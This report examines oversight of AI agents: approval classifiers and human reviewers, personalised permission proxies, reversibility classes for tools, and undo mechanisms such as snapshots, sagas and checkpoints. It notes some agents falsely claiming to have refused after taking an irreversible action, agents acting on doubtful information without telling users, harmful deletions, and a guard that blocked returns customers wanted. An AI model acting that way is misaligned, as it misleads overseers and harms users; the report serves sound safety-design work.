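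Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. The testers had no work of their own at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. In the comparison of real sessions, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who stay with manual approval may do riskier work. Many also write rules that let commands run without a prompt, as about half of active command-line users had done by June, so "manual" sessions may include many commands that no person reviewed. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, the auto mode figure will look better than it should.

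Independent studies of human reviewers have had mixed results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of eighteen agent actions, seven of which overstepped. Participants who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3% of the oversteps, so they refused about 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. A short session with frequent oversteps probably keeps people more alert than a long one with a single bad command. Other participants also had a model reviewing actions, but they still received prompts about the oversteps and approved 46.1% of them. A model reviewer may add little if the final decision goes back to someone who tends to approve requests.

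*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents in real projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They didn't become more lenient towards human programmers, and the agents' changes weren't getting smaller. Some of the increase could be trust that the agents had earned through good work, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

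Even an alert reviewer would find many prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, counts 31 reports out of 290 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

A rested person with a clear description of the consequences might do much better than Anthropic's testers. Anthropic accepted in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August study is good evidence that the classifier does better than a bored person reading a stream of commands, and many people were using the prompts that way.

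### Approvals and considered judgment

All of these reviewers are general-purpose language models with written instructions. None was trained on the answers of one particular overseer. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex's reviewer used GPT-5.4. The only information such a model has about the head of support is what she has put into the policy or said during the session. Christiano's predictor would learn from her past answers, so the results for auto mode and Auto-review are at best indirect evidence about his scheme.

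A model trained to copy an overseer's recorded approvals, which is the obvious way to build a personal proxy, can agree with the overseer almost every time and still miss dangerous actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a model that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and stop nothing. A perfect copy of the testers in the August study would let through 86% of the dangerous commands, yet it would score 100% if its developers measured it against the testers' answers.

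A model trained on a reviewer's real approvals learns her inattention along with her preferences. It should instead predict what she would decide if she understood the action's effects and had time to think about them.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with various tools. They then predicted each person's decisions from that person's other answers and the answers of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Approving every request in the test data would have matched participants' decisions about 69% of the time.

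When the predictor answered only the 26% of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. But across all requests, it wrongly granted 15.2% of those that the person had refused. Participants disagreed most about sensitive items such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, so other people's answers are least helpful where a leak would do the most harm. Wu and colleagues tested only on requests that people had answered with "always" or "never", which were probably easier to predict than the rest.

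This work still predicts people's first answers. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain et al., 2025) came closer to measuring considered judgment. In the study, 307 people described their attitude to privacy in a few sentences and then decided whether to grant permissions to smartphone apps. With the description in its prompt, GPT-4o matched 70.4% of a person's decisions, up from 66.5% without it. The researchers then showed participants some of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and asked for their views.

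In 611 cases, the participant and the model had disagreed over whether to allow access at all. After reading the model's reasons, participants sided with it 49% of the time, sided against it 42% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. They changed their minds 60% of the time when they had allowed a request that the model refused, but only 27% of the time when they had refused one that it allowed. Many of the model's apparent errors were therefore decisions that people preferred to their own. However, participants had just read the model's side of the argument, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate whether the model was right from whether it was persuasive.

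Following a person's stated preferences more closely can even make a proxy less safe. When the researchers gave a Mistral model the descriptions of users' preferences, it granted more of the clearly unnecessary requests that users had refused. These grants rose from 4.4% to 8.8% of its decisions on unnecessary requests.

*Hedwig* (2026) applies the personal approach to programming. Its agent builds a set of guidelines from a developer's decisions and comments, then asks less often about familiar work and more often about unfamiliar work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Let the Agent Do It?* why such a system should be careful about what it learns from. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that once the requests became familiar, "I stopped caring". Others approved requests without reading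 them because they had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval isn't, by itself, evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

A written comment is better evidence than a click because it takes some thought. Refusals are probably more informative than approvals for the same reason. How the question is asked also matters. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

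The support firm could collect considered judgments through its random audits. Once a week, the head of support might review forty of the agent's decisions, alongside each customer's order history and the eventual outcome, and mark those she would have refused. At an error rate of 1%, this would produce only about twenty refusals a year, so the firm would need to add cases that customers or automatic checks had flagged, and perhaps some invented ones. This would yield far fewer examples than recording every click, but they would be examples of the judgment the firm wants the proxy to predict.

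### Average accuracy and costly errors

Even when a proxy has the right target, its average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of which the overseer would refuse on reflection. At Anthropic's March error rates, the classifier would block about forty harmless commands and miss about two of the ten, so it would be right 99.6% of the time. A reviewer that approved everything would miss all ten but be right 99.9% of the time.

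Groschupp and colleagues show that a model can make different kinds of errors while its accuracy stays the same. When GPT-4o made every decision, 10.4% of its decisions granted something the user had refused. The researchers then let it grant access only at maximum confidence, required much less confidence for refusals, and passed the remaining cases to the user. The model handled 64% of cases and, on this data, made no wrongful grants. Its accuracy was still 70.4%, because it wrongly refused about 30% of the requests it decided. For a phone app, this is usually a good trade, since the user can reverse a wrong refusal in the settings but can't retrieve contacts that an app has copied.

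The reviewers of programming agents seem to have the opposite problem, with misses concentrated on damaging actions. The misses that Anthropic examined included deletions and overwritten shared code. Ji and colleagues recorded their worst result, a miss rate of 92.9%, on tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and resources. A firm should therefore test its proxy separately on each kind of action that could do serious harm. To be 95% confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of wrongful deletions, for example, the firm would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss.

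When a person should check a command also depends on the kind of action. If one command in 1,000 is an overstep and the classifier has its March error rates, only about one approved command in 5,900 is an overstep. A careful human check costing £2 is then worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about £11,700. But if one in five forced overwrites of shared code is an overstep, about 4% of those the classifier approves are still oversteps, and the same check is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about £49. A firm that applied the £11,700 threshold to these overwrites would let nearly all of them through without a human check.

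## Which actions can be undone?

A firm can't set thresholds like these until it knows which of its agent's actions it can reverse, because the thresholds depend on the harm an error leaves after any recovery. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal, define reversible actions exactly. Their definition is a useful start, but it leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice.

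### The planner's definition

A planner describes the world by its state, meaning the facts that are true at a given moment. An action is reversible if some sequence of later actions leads back to the earlier state. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, study a stricter property, uniform reversibility. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if a single sequence of actions, π, satisfies

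π[a[s]] = s, for every s in S in which the action is possible

Suppose the support agent can archive only open tickets. Reopening a ticket then always undoes the archiving, so archiving is uniformly reversible. Overwriting a postal address is reversible, but not uniformly, because each customer's old address takes a different edit to restore. The overwritten record no longer contains the old address, so only someone who kept it can make that edit.

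Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for exact restoration. First, a complete record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must already have the authority to restore that state without help. Third, nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that contains a customer's old address satisfies the first requirement. But if a courier has already left with a parcel for the wrong address, the third requirement is not met, because correcting the record won't bring the parcel back.

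### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The examples here come from the support firm.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing an unpublished help article that has saved versions | Act, then notify |
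| R2, compensable | A further action makes things good at a known, limited cost | Booking a courier that the firm can cancel for £5 | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Suspending an account that only an administrator can reinstate | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Emailing one customer's order history to another | Never act without explicit authorisation |

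An action with several effects belongs to the class of its worst effect, and a tool the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent uses it. For example, previewing a change in a file editor has no effect, but saving the change does. A firm can move an action to a lower class by saving a copy first, as long as it confirms the copy before the agent acts. Saving a copy of a file doesn't lower the class of a payment made in the same step.

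These classes depend on what the agent itself can undo. If the agent overwrites 400 addresses and only an engineer can reach the backup, the action is R3 for the agent, even though the firm can repair it in a morning. The class therefore helps the firm decide whether the agent should act alone. To estimate its exposure, the firm should ask whether anyone can restore the data, and how soon.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

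When the agent emails one customer's order history to another, the harm comes from the copy in the recipient's mailbox and from what the recipient now knows. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because the firm hasn't lost any data. The firm can delete its own copy of the message, but it can't find every forwarded copy or make anyone forget what they read.

A firm can sometimes make a leaked secret useless. If the agent reveals a password, an engineer can change it, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done with it. This doesn't work for a leaked purchase history, because the customer can't change what she bought.

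Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, instead treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate software through its screens, also classes a mistaken notification as compensable. Each view suits some emails. A correction repairs nearly all the harm from a wrong delivery date but almost none of the harm from sending an order history to the wrong person. The support firm should therefore classify emails by content and recipient, but a person or a model must then read each one before it is sent.

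Even a tool that seems only to read can disclose private data. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address to an outside server, and that address can contain the data. Waghmare and Sufi tested several approval rules on 2,158 recorded benchmark runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that required approval for writes would have caught 18 of these actions. Their own rule would have caught all 29, because it also required approval when an agent that had read data tried to contact an unapproved destination. On ordinary runs, it raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904.

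All eleven extra catches came from treating web visits as possible disclosures. The researchers used old recordings, so they couldn't observe what the agents would have done after a refusal. Saving copies before eligible file changes would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, so making files restorable would have hardly reduced the need for human attention in these benchmarks.

### Labels for 536 tools

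Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 62.1% of the tools as having no effect, 5.8% as restorable, 3.4% as compensable, 7.3% as hard to recover and 21.5% as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, 56.7% were irreversible.

These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, and only 75 of those ratings matched the draft. This 51% match rate doesn't measure the labels' accuracy, because the review wasn't independent. Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. The rate also isn't typical of the whole collection, because the sample deliberately included every restorable and compensable tool. If each class were weighted by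 its share of the 536 tools, the match rate would be about 74%.

Most of the disagreements were in the three classes between no effect and irreversible, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched. At the two extremes, 58 of 68 did. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of restorable, the review kept only one in that class and moved the other 30 to a higher one, including five to irreversible. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. It seems fairly easy to agree that a search has no effect or that a public post is irreversible. The middle cases are harder, and a firm most needs reliable labels there because it is deciding whether an undo is good enough to let the agent act alone.

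MCP also lets the makers of a tool attach hints to it, such as that it is read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with the draft labels. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. The hints can't express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed. If a firm required approval for everything from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the labels would change its decision on 61 tools, 20 of which would then run without approval. Because the labels are drafts, these disagreements don't show which source was wrong.

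Accurate hints would often make no difference. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source agent applications and toolkits handle tool calls. In 39 of them, a destructive hint did not affect whether the user received a prompt. The researchers also estimated that 70% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have neither a destructive hint nor their own confirmation step (plausible range 43% to 88%).

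### Testing the undo

A label of "restorable" is a prediction that a particular recovery procedure will work, and Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these predictions. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, a person sometimes edited it afterwards, and a script then tried to reverse the agent's edit. When the script restored the whole saved file, it erased the person's edit in all eight tests that included one. A three-way merge instead compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change. The merge preserved the person's edit in all four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

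Restoring the whole file was a complete success by the planner's standard, because the file returned to its exact earlier state. But a firm usually wants the file as it would have been if the agent had never touched it, which is a different state once a colleague has done further work.

Databases had the same problem. In one test, the agent's action created a table, somebody else added a row, and the undo deleted the table. This restored the database to its original state but also removed the new row. A more careful procedure reversed an update only if the affected row still contained the value the agent had written. At the support firm, this procedure would restore a customer's old address only if the record still showed the agent's mistake. If the customer had since phoned in a new address, the procedure would leave it in place.

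Undo commands can also undo the wrong change. Git, a version control program, saves changes in units called commits, and one way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

Closing a browser tab can't be classed as reversible or irreversible by name alone, because whether a draft survives depends on how the page handles the text and possibly on the browser. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it from the browser's history. The draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They ran Safari differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, but drafts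 survived in all three when the page had saved every change locally.

All these experiments were small and used invented data, and the researchers chose cases likely to expose weaknesses. The results show that a plausible undo can fail, but not how often undos fail in real use.

### Counting tools and counting use

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 21.5% of tools irreversible, while Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. These figures are compatible because the first counts tools and the second counts how often agents use them. A list of tools includes a file reader and an email sender once each, but an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends.

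Programming also made up almost half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, a long session with hundreds of file edits counts for far more than a short one that ends in a payment. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations. By contrast, if a support agent makes four lookups and sends one email per request, 20% of its calls are irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard, even if email is only one of its ten tools.

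Zhai and colleagues overlook this distinction in part of their theory. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that either change nothing or allow an exact undo. They claim that if the ratio is ρ, an agent taking n steps will on average take at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that it can't fully undo if the user changes the request. For a ratio of 75% and twelve steps, that is at least three actions. But the claim assumes that the agent uses the less reversible tools at least in proportion to their number. An agent that uses its twelve steps to read eleven files and send one email takes only one such action.

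The share of tools or calls that are irreversible doesn't measure harm, which also depends on how often the agent errs and how much harm each error does. Suppose the support agent sends 2,000 emails a day, and 1% of them contain a wrong delivery date that costs £1 to sort out. Those errors cost £7,300 a year. If one email that year contains the firm's whole customer list, at a cost of £200,000, it does about 27 times as much harm as all the wrong dates together. Neither measure would distinguish that email from the rest of the year's 730,000, because all of them are irreversible.

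Reversible actions can do harm too. A wrongly suspended account causes trouble until an administrator reinstates it, however completely the reinstatement works.

### Can an agent judge reversibility before it acts?

Some early work on this question used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and Waghmare and Sufi cite two examples. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained agents to return to their starting point and used this training to keep them out of states they couldn't reliably leave. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. A support agent can't safely learn by trial and error on live systems, because it might have to delete a customer database to learn that the data can't be recovered.

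*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces trial and error with records that a person writes in advance. For each tool that changes something, the person records whether another tool reverses it exactly, reverses it under certain conditions, compensates for it at some loss, or does none of these. Before a tool call, POLAR searches these records and the current database for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed actions. It scores each step from 0 to 1. For compensation, the score is the person's confidence in the record multiplied by the share of value that survives, so a confidence of 0.95 and a 10% loss give 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

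Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations. For four of the six models, the airline score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks, and the retail score of one of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

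The airline gains may have had little to do with judging reversibility. In a separate experiment with one model, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline records contained none, so it blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may do better on these tasks when they are blocked from making changes. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have requested. For such actions, asking for confirmation makes more sense than refusing. The researchers also didn't measure prevented harm or run the proposed undo sequences to see if they worked.

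In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues label every simulated tool in advance as idempotent (their term for actions that change nothing), reversible, compensable or irreversible, so the agent doesn't have to judge reversibility itself. When a user changes a request partway through a task, a program uses the labels to find the earliest conflicting action that lacks an exact undo, and works back to that point. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this produced results of about the same quality as starting again, while discarding 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. The experiment suggests that labels can be useful once someone has supplied them, but it doesn't show that an agent could write them.

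*Magentic-UI* (2025) combines fixed labels with a model's judgment. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. A language model decides whether a click needs approval, since a click could open a menu or place an order.

Models can do this kind of labelling fairly well when they have the code and clear instructions. Yao and colleagues had models read the source code of tools and decide whether each was destructive, a category that covers irreversible deletion, sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56, and the models agreed with them on 51 of those. In the other five, the models labelled an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless. Those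 errors would lead to unnecessary questions for a firm but no lost data, although the sample is too small to rule out that models sometimes miss destructive actions.

An agent in the middle of a task has limited information and a job to finish. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a customer's flight, where the search displayed one matching reservation but reported that there were two. In one experiment with 13 older agents, the researchers made the action reversible and told the agents so. Agents that had held back when the action was final now acted more often. That is reasonable if someone will notice a mistake in time to reverse it, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the doubt in at most half of the cases where they acted. Customers would often not have known that there was anything to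 undo. The newest models weren't in this experiment, but in tests where the action was final, they always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one.

A firm should also check the record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's final message. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused the task.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested two commercial programming agents, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on reconstructions of ten destructive incidents. Both ran without approval prompts. In nine of the reconstructions, neither agent did any harm in 27 sessions. In the tenth, a placeholder passed the user's specified check, and both agents then made a harmful deletion in every session. Recognising a dangerous command does little to prevent harm if the agent wrongly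 believes that the data are safe elsewhere.

In a more direct test, researchers would ask a model whether an action could be undone, then take the action and try to undo it. None of these studies did that. The support firm could run a small version on a copy of its database. The agent would change some records. An engineer would then make a few legitimate changes and try to reverse only the agent's, using the permissions available on an ordinary working day.

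## How do undo mechanisms work, and why do they fail?

An engineer who wants to reverse an agent's work usually relies on snapshots, change logs, delayed deletion or compensating actions. Each restores different things, as a single task can show. Suppose a customer called J. Patel asks the support agent to merge her two accounts. The agent plans five steps:

1. Write her new address on the account she is keeping.
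2. Delete the other account.
3. Refund £30 for a lamp that appears on both accounts, through an outside payment company.
4. Book a courier to collect the extra lamp.
5. Email her to confirm everything.

At step four, the courier's system rejects the booking because the name and postcode don't match. A staff member investigates and finds that the accounts belong to two different people called J. Patel, who happened to buy the same lamp. The agent has overwritten an address, deleted an account that somebody still uses, and refunded £30 that the firm didn't owe.

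### Four ways to undo the task

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment, and an engineer restores it by replacing the current data with the copy. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a running program that also records how far the program had got, so that it can resume from there. Restoring a snapshot from just before step one brings back the address and the account, but not the £30, which has left through the payment company, whose systems the snapshot doesn't cover. The restore also removes the firm's own record of the refund, which makes the loss harder to spot. If the latest snapshot dates from 2 a.m. and the agent made its mistake at 11 a.m., restoring the whole database discards nine hours of everybody else's work.

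A change log records the old and new values of each field that changes. To undo the task, the engineer restores the old values one by one, working backwards from the newest entry. Other people's work survives, as long as nobody has since edited the same records. The log can restore the deleted account only if it holds the account's full contents, not just a note of the deletion. Many firms combine the two methods by restoring last night's snapshot and then replaying the log up to the moment before the mistake.

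With delayed deletion, the system marks the account as deleted and hides it, and a separate program erases it after, say, 30 days. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore the account by removing the mark. This is quick and needs no engineer, but it can't recover the old address, which the agent overwrote instead of deleting.

Compensating actions cancel earlier steps by taking further ones. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the best-known version, the saga, in 1987 for long jobs that a database can't treat as a single all-or-nothing change. Each step T has a matching compensation C. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to language model agents and write the whole sequence as

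T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

If step j fails, the system compensates for step j − 1 first and works back to step 1. Working backwards matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that created an account and then added an order to it has to remove the order before the account. In the Patel task, the firm asks for the £30 back, restores the deleted account, and then restores the old address.

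| Mechanism | Address | Account | £30 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from just before the task | Restored | Restored | Still paid, and missing from the firm's records |
| Change log | Restored | Restored if the log holds its full contents | Still paid, but on record |
| Delayed deletion | Still wrong | Restored during the holding period | Still paid |
| Compensating actions | Restored if the agent saved the old one | Restored if a copy still exists | Recovered if the customer or payment company cooperates |

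Only the saga can recover the £30, and only with someone else's help. It also needs a log, a snapshot or delayed deletion to supply the old address and the account's contents, so it supplements those mechanisms rather than replacing them.

None of the four could have recalled the email. Fortunately, the agent had left sending it until last, so the task failed before its commit point, the step after which an effect can no longer be withdrawn. If the agent had sent the email first, one J. Patel might have learned what the other J. Patel had bought.

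### Undo in recent agent systems

Few agent systems offer much support for undo. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes in it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of an agent's files and conversation before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, writes a note about what went wrong, and restarts from there with the note. On 82 long engineering tasks, agents using GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% when they could rewind, compared with 62.2% when they could only continue from their current state.

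One task shows why rewinding helps. The agent had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, six of which were deliberately broken test files that had to stay unchanged. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. Without rewind, the agent made new broken files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents didn't match the originals, so the task failed. With rewind, the agent returned to just before the listing, which restored the original files and kept its repairs to the library.

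A partial undo can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the conversation but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents with no rewind. Rewinding only the conversation leaves the agent working from a history that no longer matches its files.

The benchmark made it easy for the agent to notice its mistakes, because after each submission a program reported which requirement the agent had failed. A support agent that merges the wrong accounts gets no such report. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it does not undo a payment or a message to an outside service.

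*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the agent to notice that it is in trouble. A second model reviews the work when the agent asks for help and also at intervals that shorten when the task seems to be going badly. If this model decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The system passes on lessons from the abandoned attempt but leaves out claims about the current state, because a claim such as "the settings file is fixed" may be false after a restore. Average success rates rose by up to 6.57 percentage points.

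The evidence for compensation is thinner. Chang and Geng tried SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, such as getting a family together for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. In one problem, an accident tripled travel times to the airport. They report that SagaLLM adjusted the plan correctly while three of four ordinary models did not, but they give no success rates. The agents only wrote schedules, so compensation never had to cancel a real booking.

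STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, aims to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares this to a rollback mechanism and reports that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. Outside cloud operations, it found only one study of agent applications in live use.

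### The recovery window

Even a perfect undo is available only for a limited time, the recovery window. It therefore works only if

time to notice the error + time to start the restore < recovery window

Suppose the support firm backs up its customer database every night and keeps the seven latest copies. On day 1 the agent overwrites 400 addresses. The last clean copy is from the night before, and a new backup replaces it on the night of day 7. On day 10 a customer complains about a missing parcel, and an engineer finds that all seven backups contain the wrong addresses. Every backup ran on schedule and would restore without a fault, but the firm needed to notice the error by day 7 to recover the addresses.

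The firm can lengthen the window cheaply by also keeping one backup from each of the previous eight weeks. A weekly copy may be several days older than the mistake, but the engineer needs only the 400 addresses from it, and few of those customers will have moved in between. A change log that goes back 90 days would let the engineer recover the addresses more precisely.

Noticing errors sooner also helps, but random audits are least effective against slow faults. Suppose staff check 5% of the agent's edits and recognise every error they see. A fault that causes ten wrong edits a day has only a 3% chance of going unnoticed for seven days. If it causes one a day, the chance is about 70%. The slow fault does less damage each day, but a much larger share of that damage becomes permanent. The firm should therefore base the length of its undo window on the errors it finds late, not on its average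 time to notice one.

Agents are poor at noticing their own errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse records of 95 failed tasks by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the task failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool raised some kind of alarm in 29 cases, but the response never fully removed the error.

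In 35 of the 95 tasks, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. The researchers report checking only 11 of the model's records by hand. The sample also contained only failures, so it left out tasks in which agents noticed an error and recovered. Still, the support firm could face the same problem. If the agent merged the two Patel accounts because it was following instructions to match customers by name, restoring the accounts and letting it continue would lead to another wrong merge.

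### Backups that disappear with the data

A recovery window can also disappear when a single action deletes both the data and the backup. PocketOS came close to this in April 2026. Railway's 48-hour hold didn't cover the agent's request, and the attached backups seemed to disappear with the database, so recovery depended on disaster-recovery copies at another site. Railway restored the data, apparently in full, but that couldn't undo the 30 hours a car-rental firm had spent without its booking system.

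A backup protects data much less when one action can destroy both the original and the backup. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mistake deletes the firm's database and, independently, the same chance that another mistake deletes its backup. The chance of losing both in one year is 1 in 1,000,000. If the same mistake deletes both, the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as if the firm had no backup.

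To check for this, the support firm should list every password and access token on the agent's machine, including any that nobody meant the agent to use, and find out whether any can delete a backup. A safer arrangement lets the agent's systems add backups but requires a separate account, which the agent can't reach, to delete old ones.

### Actions repeated after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can lead it to repeat a payment. In the Patel task, a restored agent has no record of the £30 refund, so it may issue the refund again.

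Payment companies usually prevent duplicate payments with a reference number for each request. If the same number arrives twice, the company treats the second request as a copy and doesn't pay again. An ordinary program saves the number and resends it, but a language model rewrites the request after a restore and may make up a new number, so the company treats it as a new payment.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. They placed the checkpoint just before a payment. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. These few trials used one model and a scenario designed to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it happens in practice. But a dishonest payee could exploit it by crashing the agent after each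 payment.

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. If a manager gives the agent a single-use code for one large refund, restoring the agent to a point before the refund gives it the code again. Zheng and colleagues' test server accepted the reused code in both trials when it checked only that the code was genuine, but rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used codes.

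The researchers propose keeping a record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with that record. It would return the earlier result if the request was really the same, and block the request if something had changed, such as the recipient. They have not built this system, and the second model could make mistakes.

Failures can come from agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) as well as from unpredictable models. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with no language model involved. After a crash, LangGraph repeated work that it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI repeated finished steps after a restore, although its documentation says that it resumes "without re-running completed work". When several processes resumed the same approved action at once, every process carried it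 out in 36 of 40 test configurations.

The same thing can happen without any restore. If the connection drops after a server carries out a request but before it confirms, the agent can't tell whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on twelve office and software tasks. The models succeeded in 83.5% of normal trials. With the confirmation blocked, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where they had succeeded in normal trials. Simply retrying produced a duplicate action in 53.3% of trials. Newer commercial models showed a similar gap between ordinary success and recovery.

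Attaching a fixed reference number to each request let every recovery succeed without duplicates on the three tasks where the server checked the number. On five tasks where the server ignored it, retrying caused a duplicate every time. Adding the numbers is therefore not enough, and a firm also needs to know what each outside service does with them.

Sagas can also fail when a confirmation is lost, because they assume that a failed step had no effect. Suppose the courier in the Patel task had accepted the booking before the connection dropped. The saga would reverse steps one to three but leave the booking in place, and a driver would come to collect a lamp from somebody who wanted to keep it. The agent should ask the courier whether the booking exists before retrying or compensating.

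For refunds, the firm can have ordinary code, not the model, create the reference number from the order number and the reason for the refund, so that a reworded request still gets the same number. But the payment company will also reject a genuine second refund for the same order and reason. Staff will have to issue that refund by hand, which is usually cheaper than paying many customers twice.

### Compensations that nobody has tried

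The agent's ordinary steps may run thousands of times a month, so people soon notice faults in them, but a compensation may run for the first time when something goes wrong. By then the payment company may have changed its rules, or the agent may lack permission to restore an account. If each of the three compensations in the Patel task works 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will work only about 86% of the time.

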